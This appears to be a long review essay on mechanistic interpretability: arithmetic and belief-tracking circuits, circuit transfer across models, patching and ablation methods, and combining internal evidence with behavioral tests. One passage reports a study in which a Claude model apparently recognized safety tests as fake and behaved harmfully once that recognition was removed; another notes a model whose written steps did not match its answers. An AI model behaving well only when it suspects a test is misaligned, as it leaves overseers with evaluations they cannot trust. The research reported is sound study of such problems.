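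Looking inside the model solves only part of the problem. A circuit that starts returning 5 when an input reaches 57 would differ from one that does not. But if a circuit adds correctly up to 15 digits and then fails, we could still say either that it adds but breaks down on long numbers, or that it computes something else that matches addition up to that length.

Block discusses a similar question about conversation. No person can keep talking for 500 years, but we might still say that people have an unlimited capacity for conversation if we ignore death, boredom and limited memory. He accepts that his machine would probably lack this capacity, but adds that we can only state the idealization by saying which parts of the mind produce conversation and which only limit it. Anyone who says that a model can add numbers of any length if we ignore its limitations has to make the same distinction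 inside the model.

Barman and colleagues trained several small models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them. The table gives the share of completely correct answers for two of them.

| Model and training | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, text only | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, with number features | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
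| Qwen3 0.6B, text only | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, with number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The number features add waves to the model's input that make each number's digits easier to read, and extra training signals encourage the model to track digits and carries. The column positions show the model which digits belong in the same column, but not how to add or carry them. Both methods helped a great deal, so these architectures are not limited to the lengths they trained on, but accuracy still dropped sharply on longer numbers.

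To see what had changed inside Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers trained linear probes on sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. They looked at the model's activity at the point where it is about to answer:

| Information | Text only | With number features |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Last digit of the second number | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Last digit of the sum | 12.7% | 84.8% |

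Guessing would give 10 percent, so the model trained on text alone encodes the last digits of both numbers clearly, but its encoding of the sum's last digit is barely detectable. The number features fixed this, but the model still got almost every problem wrong when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training. Barman and colleagues conclude that a good internal representation of numbers does not guarantee that a model follows the rule for adding them.

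The model solves most problems of the lengths it trained on, so it must work out the last digit at some point, despite the low figure of 12.7 percent. It may do so only when it reaches that digit, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The argument about longer numbers also has a gap, because the probes used numbers with at most three digits, while the failures occurred with 16 or more. The representation may have been good for short numbers and bad for long ones. Barman and colleagues caution that their probes do not fully separate trouble with representing long numbers from trouble with applying the rule.

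Another of their experiments is evidence for the second kind of trouble, at least in one model. They gave Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, an explicit procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time and asked it to write down every step, so it could use the page as a person would. With five-digit numbers it got 90 of 100 sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those cases. With 35-digit numbers it got 39 right.

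For 55,900 + 40,560, the steps the model wrote lead to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its steps. It almost always removed the right digits from the two numbers, so it kept track of its position. But it got the carry right in only 49 percent of steps, about as often as if it had written the same value every time.

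The right answers must have come largely from some other process, which is consistent with several mechanisms running in parallel. A teacher grading the same work from a student would accept the answers but would not say that the student had used the method. The result partly restores the argument from heuristics, because the model had the rule in front of it and plenty of room to write, yet could not use the rule when its usual way of adding failed.

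### Disputes about evidence and disputes about words

Some of the remaining disagreements would disappear if everyone knew exactly how a model works and how it would answer every possible problem. People would then know whether the neurons in Llama follow separate rules or read their answers from circles, and whether a model fails on long numbers because it misreads them or because it loses the carry.

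People could still disagree about whether an ability that fails beyond 15 digits counts as addition, or whether a mechanism that handles beliefs and Python lists alike counts as theory of mind, but those disagreements are about what the words mean.

The same applies to tests that combine several skills. Barman and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to write a general formula for the solution to each of 214 word problems and then to use it on a matching problem with different numbers. It wrote the right formula for 191. Of those, it then got 181 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. Whether it "can solve" the problems with long numbers depends on whether solving includes doing the calculation.

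Evidence can still help determine what a word applies to. One objection to Block is that he gives "intelligent" a new meaning by making it depend on internal processing. He answers with a story about Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. We stop calling Jones a genius once we know this, but we haven't changed what "genius" means, because our ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances.

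Block adds that "intelligence" may work like the name of a natural kind, such as a chemical substance. Scientists can discover that something with all the usual signs of a substance is not that substance. What counts as intelligent would then depend partly on how people think. Block accepts that he might have to call his machine intelligent if human thinking turned out to work the same way. On this view, research on how people add is relevant to whether a model with many small rules can add.

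The answer may also be indeterminate. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about whether our mental terms apply to them, in which case we would have to decide how to use those terms. They also mention evidence that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of one-off rules, which may make its behavior "less psychological" than if it followed a few general ones. It seems right to treat this as a matter of degree, because rules can be more or less general. Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to revise their concepts of particular capacities as they learn more about the mechanisms, and perhaps to end up with categories made for models instead of people.

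Researchers can study whether a model adds before anyone settles what "add" means, because people who disagree about the word can still agree on test results. They can test whether the model gives correct sums for new pairs of numbers, whether it still does so when the numbers have 20 more digits, and whether it can follow a written procedure when its shortcuts fail.

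## From small open models to the strongest systems

Most of the circuits researchers have traced come from models anyone can download, and most of these models are small. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that direct searches for circuits rarely cover models with more than about 8 billion parameters. The work on belief tracking in a 405-billion-parameter model is an exception. Yet disputes about what AI can do usually concern stronger systems with closed weights. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. A finding about a small model is evidence about a stronger one only if something carries over between them.

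### What could carry over

Suppose an attention head in a small model copies a name from earlier in the text. If a larger model has a head in the corresponding place that does the same, the component carries over. If it follows the same steps with parts in other places, the algorithm carries over. If it has a part that copies names but uses that part in a different procedure, only the function carries over.

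Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

- *Function:* they do the same job.
- *Position:* they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- *Development:* they appear at the same point in training.
- *Relation:* they interact with other parts in the same way.
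- *Configuration:* they occupy similar regions in the space of the models' weights or activations.

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary for claiming that two circuits do the same thing, but each of the others strengthens the claim. Relation is probably the most important addition for judging a capacity, because it comes closest to showing that both models take the same steps.

To see which kinds of correspondence hold in an easy case, Trott compared models that differ as little as possible. The Pythia family includes nine training runs for each of several sizes, which use the same data but start from different random parameters. Trott examined four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. Each head's score for a sentence is

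`score = sum of attention from each token to the one before it / (number of tokens − 1)`

In a sentence of four tokens, a head that gives the previous token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention scores 0.8.

In all four sizes, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence of consistency than these correlations, since any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, and the layer varied even more between sizes.

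Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that they play the same role in the models' predictions. But if repeating the training of a tiny model can move a simple component to another layer, researchers have little reason to expect a complicated component to stay in the same place in a frontier model.

### From one model to a larger one

An early test of whether circuits transfer between models used sentences in which a model has to work out that John gave the milk to Mary. Other researchers had found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and "mover heads" copy the remaining name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all of these kinds of heads in GPT-2 Medium too.

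The "negative" mover heads, however, behaved differently in the two models. These heads make whatever name they attend to less likely. In the small model they attend to all the names, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. In the medium model one of them attends only to the repeated name, and it contributed more than any other head to the model's preference for the right answer. The general procedure carried over to the medium model, but a description of negative heads based on the small model would have been wrong about this one.

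Merullo and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Medium reuses much of the circuit for another task, naming the color of an object in a list. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78 percent) were the same. This is transfer between tasks within one model, and the percentage depends on how many heads count as important.

The parts of a circuit can also carry over when the description of what they do does not. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) modifies the usual example by adding a remark that Mary was happy before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. Both names now appear twice, so a procedure that discards repeated names has no name left to output, but GPT-2 Small still prefers "Mary" about 89 percent of the time.

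The table shows the right name's lead in logits in the full model and in the original circuit. Faithfulness is the lead in the circuit divided by the lead in the full model.

| Sentence | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain because of how it was tested. Researchers had set everything outside the circuit to average values, which also cut off the signal that Mary's name was repeated. The remaining heads could detect only John's repetition, so they always correctly suppressed John's name. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer sentences, they found all of the old heads again, with some added connections. But the three-step algorithm that researchers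 had attributed to those heads failed on a slightly longer sentence in the same model.

Shao and colleagues tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They scored how important each attention head and MLP is in the small model, then trained a map that turns these scores into scores for the larger model's components. They kept only the highest-scoring components and measured faithfulness for circuits of many sizes. The table shows the area under the resulting curve on a multiple-choice task. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the learned map's improvement over a random map as a share of the improvement achieved by a direct search in the larger model.

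| Models | Random map | Learned map | Direct search | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

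The paper reports recovery rates of 103 percent for the first pair, 45 to 50 percent for the other Llama pairs and 28 to 33 percent for Qwen. But each rate is the learned map's score divided by the direct search's score, without first subtracting the score of a random map. Subtracting that score removes most of the apparent recovery in Qwen. Success with the first pair was also easier to achieve because the direct search did poorly in the 3B model.

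Shao and colleagues tried a simpler map on the first pair, matching layers by relative depth, but it did no better than a random one. This agrees with Trott's finding that position is a poor guide.

Another approach asks whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either one works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, create variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own variant more than that of the other network. If *p* is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, then

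`congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|`

If two networks use the same mechanism, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on small, hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sort the list and two count. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the sentences about John and Mary, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium, were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

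Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B on this task, since the two appear to share a mechanism. That would save a great deal of work, but Sun and Toneva made their variants by changing parts that earlier studies had found to be outside the circuit, so the method has not yet replaced a circuit search in a large model. Because model families differ, a result from an open model also may not hold for another company's model of the same size.

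Both methods require access to the larger model's internal activity, so an outsider cannot use them to check whether a circuit found in Llama also exists in GPT-5.

### Long additions as a test from outside

Outsiders can still compare a closed model's mistakes with those that a known mechanism should cause. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) collected addition mistakes from Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. These were leading models of 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Each model received 100 addition problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and was told to write only the answer. All of them became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

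Two kinds of mistake were especially common. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, it might answer 5,679,006, which is 5,555,550 + 123,456. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance. In a "close carry" error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, as in 10 + 19 = 39, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

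Misalignments and close carries together account for 92.4 percent of the errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 percent in Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9 percent in GPT-5. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misalignments.

At least one account of a small model predicts errors on close carries. Wen and colleagues proposed that Qwen3-4B estimates the carry as a continuous amount and rounds it down. When the next column to the right adds up to 9, this amount is between 0.9 and 1, so a slight overestimate produces a false carry. When the column adds up to 10, the amount is between 1 and 1.1, so a slight underestimate loses the carry. The larger models most often went wrong by one digit in these two cases.

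If models look only one digit ahead, the prediction is narrower. They should have to guess when the next column adds up to 9, but not when it adds up to 10. Bie and colleagues count mistakes in both cases as close carries, so their totals do not distinguish this explanation from rounding. Sorting the mistakes by the two digits in the column would separate the two explanations.

They also asked whether a model's carrying mistakes are independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, its chance of getting *n* of them right is

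`(1 − p)^n`

With *p* = 0.02 and 15 close carries, the formula gives 74 percent. The test used problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many a model got right before its first mistake. The formula fit Gemma 3 27B well and the other models less exactly. It could be refined, because it treats all close carries alike, while under the rounding account an amount of 0.99 should cause more mistakes than one of 0.90.

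Similar mistakes can have different causes, however. GPT-J's wrong sums, for example, are often off by ten, which looks like a carrying mistake but probably isn't one. If a closed model makes the errors that a small model's mechanism would produce, that mechanism is a good candidate explanation, but the match doesn't prove that the closed model uses it.

Digit misalignment is harder to predict from the circuits found so far. The best-known circuits for addition come from models that read each number as a single token, so those models have no digits to line up. Bie and colleagues trace part of the problem to how models split up longer numbers. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, and it was less accurate when this left one or two digits at the end. But models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping may prevent some errors as well as cause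 others.

Gemma 3 27B could connect the two kinds of research. Its weights are open, so researchers could trace what goes wrong inside it when it misaligns two numbers, then use that mechanism to predict which sums closed models will get wrong.

### Written reasoning and tools

When Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to run code in the same study, it usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers, so it hardly used an addition circuit. It was the only system whose accuracy did not fall substantially, though it still made mistakes when it failed to run a program or copied the result incorrectly. To explain its answers, researchers would have to study what leads it to use the tool and how it copies the output, because the way the network adds by itself would explain very little.

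Written reasoning raises a similar problem. Every token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. If it writes "carry 1" and reads that later, the carry has passed through the text and not only through the network. As Bie and colleagues point out, Nikankin and colleagues' rules explain answers a model produces in a single pass. A reasoning model may use the same rules for each small step, or it may break the problem into steps that need different ones.

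Patching also becomes harder because it works best with two runs that match token by token, and changing one early step may lead the model to write different text from then on. Researchers also can't assume that the written steps show how the model reached its answer. When Qwen3-32B wrote out a procedure for addition, most of its correct answers did not match the result of its own steps.

Agents combine a language model with memory, tools and sometimes other models. Van Duijn and colleagues call the program that connects these parts a harness, and ask whether a capacity belongs to the model or to the whole system. They mention the card game Hanabi, in which language models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. They also compare an agent's external storage to a notebook that a person reliably consults, which some philosophers count as part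 of that person's thinking. If the storage counts as part of the agent's thinking in the same way, finding no circuit for an ability in the model would not show that the agent lacks it. Part of the mechanism would be ordinary program code, which researchers can read more easily than a network if they have access to it.

Van Duijn and colleagues find no mechanistic studies of agents and list only one entry on agents' internal representations. That entry compares the design of agents with a theory of consciousness and does not measure anything inside a model.

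### Studies that only a laboratory can do

Companies can examine the internals of their own models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In July 2026, another Anthropic team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model from 2025.

The researchers looked for activity that makes the model ready to say a particular word, now or later, even if it never does. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the activity of the final layer, and averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

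`J = average of (change in final-layer activity / small change in this layer's activity)`

Applying *J* to the model's activity gives a list of words that this activity tends to make the model produce. The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect that occurs only in one context.

The model uses these representations for more than preparing words. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache with colleagues, describes one experiment in which researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for the country's currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the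 passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

The model apparently uses one representation to answer questions about the language and something else to continue writing in it. Researchers who studied only how it continues a text could therefore find a real mechanism but miss the one it uses to answer questions. Small open models may have the same division, though not necessarily in the same place.

The study also shows that internal access can affect how researchers interpret a behavioral test. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in these representations, which suggests that the model recognized it was being tested. When the researchers removed the representations, the model sometimes behaved in harmful ways that it had not before. Someone who saw only the original answers would have overestimated the model's safety.

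A company can also compare a model with its earlier versions and train it again to test an explanation. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. Outsiders can run such experiments on open models, but not on closed frontier models.

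The researchers acknowledge that the method, in its basic form, finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Independent checking is also difficult. According to the commentary's cover page, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings in an open-weight model. His replication supports the method and suggests that the phenomenon is not unique to Claude, but it does not confirm the measurements in Sonnet 4.5.

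Dehaene and Naccache asked whether ideas enter these representations gradually or all at once, as they believe happens with conscious perception in people. Anthropic's researchers then ran further analyses and found that when the evidence was ambiguous, early layers represented the ambiguity while later ones switched abruptly to one interpretation. Outsiders can propose a test that a company had not planned and state in advance which result would count against the company's explanation, but they rely on the company to run it.

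## How to combine interventions with behavioral controls

Researchers can use behavioral tests to decide which mechanisms inside a model are worth tracing. Once they have found a mechanism, they can use it to predict which new tests the model will fail. On this view, neither kind of evidence is final, and starting from behavior, as Friedman and Duede recommend, is only the first step. Millière and Rathkopf describe a cycle in which researchers keep revising the task, their idea of the capacity and their account of the mechanism, looking for the combination that predicts and explains the most.

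### How each kind of evidence corrects the other

In false-belief stories, the verb "thinks" makes models favor the object's original location more, and *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect when the question is about the other character in the story. This suggests looking for a component that responds to the verb and favors the original location no matter whose belief the question is about.

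Controls can also correct the label that researchers give to a component. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that must choose a grammatical gender when translating "the doctor" into Spanish. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. If every doctor in the researchers' texts is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may be responding to doctors or to men, and only a response to doctors would suggest that the model is biased. Adding texts about female doctors and about men with other jobs would distinguish between these two explanations.

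A known mechanism can also predict mistakes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks, including one in which a model says whether an item's price falls between two given amounts. The researchers located activity that carries the steps of the solution. They then made the prompts less familiar, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and copied this activity from each new prompt into prompts the model had already answered correctly. If this made the model repeat its answer to the new prompt, they predicted that the answer was right. They scored each method by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. On unfamiliar prompts, their method improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods, which included the model's own confidence and ordinary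 probes.

A successful prediction does not prove that the mechanism is right, however. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could get every training string right either by counting opening and closing parentheses or by checking that they nest properly. The string ")(" separates the two rules, because the counts match but the nesting fails. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. Yet ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule. The effect of ablating a head on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with its effect on new strings. Researchers therefore need to repeat their interventions on the new items as well as compare the answers.

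### Four stages

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) divides the comparison of models with people into four stages. Its running example is Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which a person works out the pattern in a grid and picks the missing piece.

1. *Adapt the task.* Other researchers had turned the shapes into digits so that language models could read them. The new version has to keep the relations that make the puzzle informative.
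2. *State the linking hypothesis*, which says what in the model corresponds to what in people. It might link the model's choice to a person's choice, or the length of its written reasoning to a person's response time.
3. *Compare the results*, above all on the items where rival theories disagree.
4. *Compare models and altered versions of them*, to find out which features the match depends on.

Researchers can use evidence from inside a model at the second and third stages, if they link an internal representation to a human measure, and at the fourth stage, through ablation. Shah and colleagues advise using several linking hypotheses, because a good match under one may disappear under another.

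Shah and colleagues' framework is for deciding when a model helps to explain human thought. To judge whether a model has a capacity, researchers need less human data, but they have more need for a list of other ways the model could produce the same behavior. Shah and colleagues also treat a good behavioral match as the starting point for causal work. A study of capacities also needs to use what it learns about the mechanism to write new behavioral test items.

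### A joint study in six steps

With those changes, a study could proceed as follows:

1. Define the capacity and its rivals. For reasoning about beliefs, the rivals might be a general signal for outdated information and a habit of naming the first location in the text.
2. Write matched items that differ only in something a rival depends on.
3. Write down, before running anything, what each rival predicts for the model's answers and for each intervention. If two rivals make the same predictions throughout, the study cannot separate them and needs another item or another intervention.
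4. Find the circuit on one set of items.
5. Test it on another set, with new wording and with items that don't involve minds.
6. Repeat the study in other models, then use the mechanism to write harder items and start again.

Keeping the fourth and fifth steps separate matters because a search over many layers and positions will find some where an intervention works by luck. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) chose where to intervene using 128 questions, then ran the interventions on 512 questions from a different test.

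### A worked example

Suppose a model reads stories in which someone moves an object, and chooses between the old and the new location. In half of the belief items the character misses the move, and in the other half the character sees it. The photograph items have the same structure. A third set asks only where the object is now. The researchers find a circuit on some of the belief items and ablate it while the model answers new items of all three kinds. The numbers here are invented:

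| Items | Before ablation | If the circuit is specific to beliefs | If it handles records in general | If ablation does general damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Photograph | 88% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Present location | 96% | 96% | 96% | 55% |

A simple measure of specificity is

`specificity = drop on belief items − drop on photograph items`

The drop in belief accuracy minus the drop in photograph accuracy is 40 − 0 = 40 points if the circuit is specific to beliefs and 40 − 38 = 2 points if it is general. With 200 photograph items, chance could move a score of 88 percent by about 4.5 points either way, so the study could easily distinguish these outcomes. If photograph accuracy fell to 70 percent, the circuit might contain both a shared part and a specific one, and the researchers would have to ablate its parts separately.

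An accuracy of 50 percent could mean that the model is guessing or that it always names the object's present location, which is right when the character saw the move and wrong when the character missed it. Only the second pattern suggests that the model has specifically lost track of outdated beliefs. The researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the items in each set where the character saw the move and those where the character missed it.

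Calling a circuit "specific to beliefs" also means only that the circuit isn't needed for the other items tested. If the same ablation also made the model fail questions about a misleading signpost, the circuit would be for handling representations that can be wrong, whether or not anyone believes them.

Sahin and colleagues used nearly this set of items, plus Python code, and found a largely shared signal. Their account of the mechanism also leads to new behavioral controls. With only two locations, a signal to use the stored value looks the same as a push toward one of the two places. They propose stories with three or more possible answers, or with two characters who hold different beliefs. They also suggest stories in which a character sees the object move and later hears, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. A model that has only learned to keep the old value when someone misses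 a move might fail on these.

### Donors and random changes

A patch may work only because the donor run supplies the answer, as may have happened when Naganna and colleagues repaired failed sums. *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (2026) describes patching activity from a question in English into the same question in another language. The models then sometimes gave the correct English answer, which could look like evidence that they already had it. When the activity came from a different English question, 52 to 82.5 percent of the output was still in Latin script, but the rate of exact matches with the correct English answer fell from 4.1–25.5 percent to at most 0.8 percent. The patch could therefore change the script whatever the donor question was, but getting the right answer depended on using the same question in the donor run.

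A mismatched donor tests whether the content of the activity matters, while random noise of the same size tests whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. *RouteVerify* (2026) cautions that beating noise is not enough, because real activity has structure that noise lacks, even when the activity is unrelated to the right answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires a matched donor to beat both a donor with different tokens and patches to randomly chosen attention heads. Copying a run's activity back into the same run is also a useful check, because any change in the answer would reveal an error in the procedure.

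In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) combined such donors with matched prompts. A typical conflict prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The model should favor "forest", but "hospital" competes with it. The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a neutral word, such as "class". In one small Gemma model, the lead of "forest" over "hospital" in log probability was 16.78 in the control prompt and 8.03 in the conflict prompt, so the familiar meaning reduced the lead by 8.75. All 11 models tested showed a reduction on average.

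Wang then patched activity from control prompts into conflict prompts at the word being defined, the word giving its new meaning, and the later mention of the defined word. This restored 92 to 106 percent of the lost lead in five models. Recovery was lower in all 142 cases when the activity for the new meaning came from another item instead. That item usually had a different word in that position, so the result does not show whether the model lost the link between word and definition or received the wrong word.

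The study's patching also cannot explain one of its behavioral results. In the behavioral tests, a stronger familiar association predicted more interference for three of the four kinds of redefinition, but Wang patched only the fourth kind, in which a word means its opposite. A study that combines the two methods has to intervene on the items that show the effect being explained.

### Wrong answers and methods of ablation

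Many circuit studies, including those on arithmetic and belief tracking, analyze only items that the model answers correctly. A circuit found this way may explain the model's successes but not its failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked this for the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small. The model chooses the wrong name in fewer than 1 percent of them, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model more than 99 percent of the time without explaining any of its mistakes.

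They therefore measured agreement separately for right and wrong answers. They tested one circuit traced by hand and others found by three automatic search methods. They also compared two ways of switching off the rest of the model: setting its activity to average values, and replacing it with activity from a similar sentence with three different names.

| Circuit | Right answers, averages | Wrong answers, averages | Right answers, replacement | Wrong answers, replacement |
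|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

All four circuits reproduce the model's successes much better than its mistakes. This may be partly because mistakes often have small margins, so any approximation can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice science tests but remained for these sentences.

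Results also depend on the ablation method. For the circuit traced by hand, agreement on wrong answers is 15 percent with one method and 41 percent with the other. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that standard scores ranked worse circuits above better ones most often when researchers set the excluded parts to zero. A conclusion that holds under only one method may be due more to the method than to the model.

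To find the missing causes, Zhang and colleagues then added the outputs of other attention heads at particular positions to the hand-traced circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the mistakes, up from 14.2 percent before the extension. The best random extension reproduced 41.3 percent. Agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 points with the extended circuit.

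One cause of the mistakes was the object being given. The researchers replaced the information the added heads received about the object, such as a bone, with what they would have received about a different one, such as a snack. The circuit then went back to the right name in 107 of the 137 mistakes it had newly reproduced. The object should not affect who receives it, and studying only right answers would have given no reason to suspect that it did. This finding suggests a new behavioral control that keeps the names and changes only the object.

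Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how many right and wrong answers a study used, because there can be very few wrong ones. They left out one addition test on which the models made only seven mistakes.

### Predicting success in other formats

Someone who can solve 2 + 5 can also solve "two plus five", but language models that can solve the first often can't solve the second. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity predicts when it can solve both. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

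To find the circuit for each format, they paired every problem with a version that has the opposite signs, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. For each MLP neuron they then estimated how far it moves the model from its answer to the second problem toward its answer to the first:

`score = (activation on the original − activation on the partner) × effect per unit of change`

This is a fast approximation to activation patching. It uses whatever answers the model gives, right or wrong, so it needs no answer key. The circuit for a format is the 1 percent of neurons with the highest average scores, and

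`overlap = neurons in both circuits / neurons in at least one of them`

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, whereas two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models do better on formats that share more neurons with numerals. Models with more overlap were also more accurate, although with only 13 models the correlation for Italian is not statistically significant.

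The researchers also predicted success on single problems by adding up the scores of the numeral circuit's neurons on each problem written in words. Solved problems tended to have higher totals, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The totals predicted failure better than success, because the model almost always failed when the circuit was hardly involved but still often failed when it was strongly involved. Actual patching supported the link between the circuit and success. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model more often solved problems on which the circuit had a larger effect.

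In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the circuit did not clearly outperform entropy, a simpler measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In English, the circuit accounted for 11.0 percent of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9 percent. The figures were 5.3 and 20.4 percent in Spanish, and 6.0 and 11.1 percent in Italian. The circuit did at least as well as two probes trained on 2,000 labeled problems, and it added information that entropy lacked. But someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust could get most of the benefit from the output probabilities.

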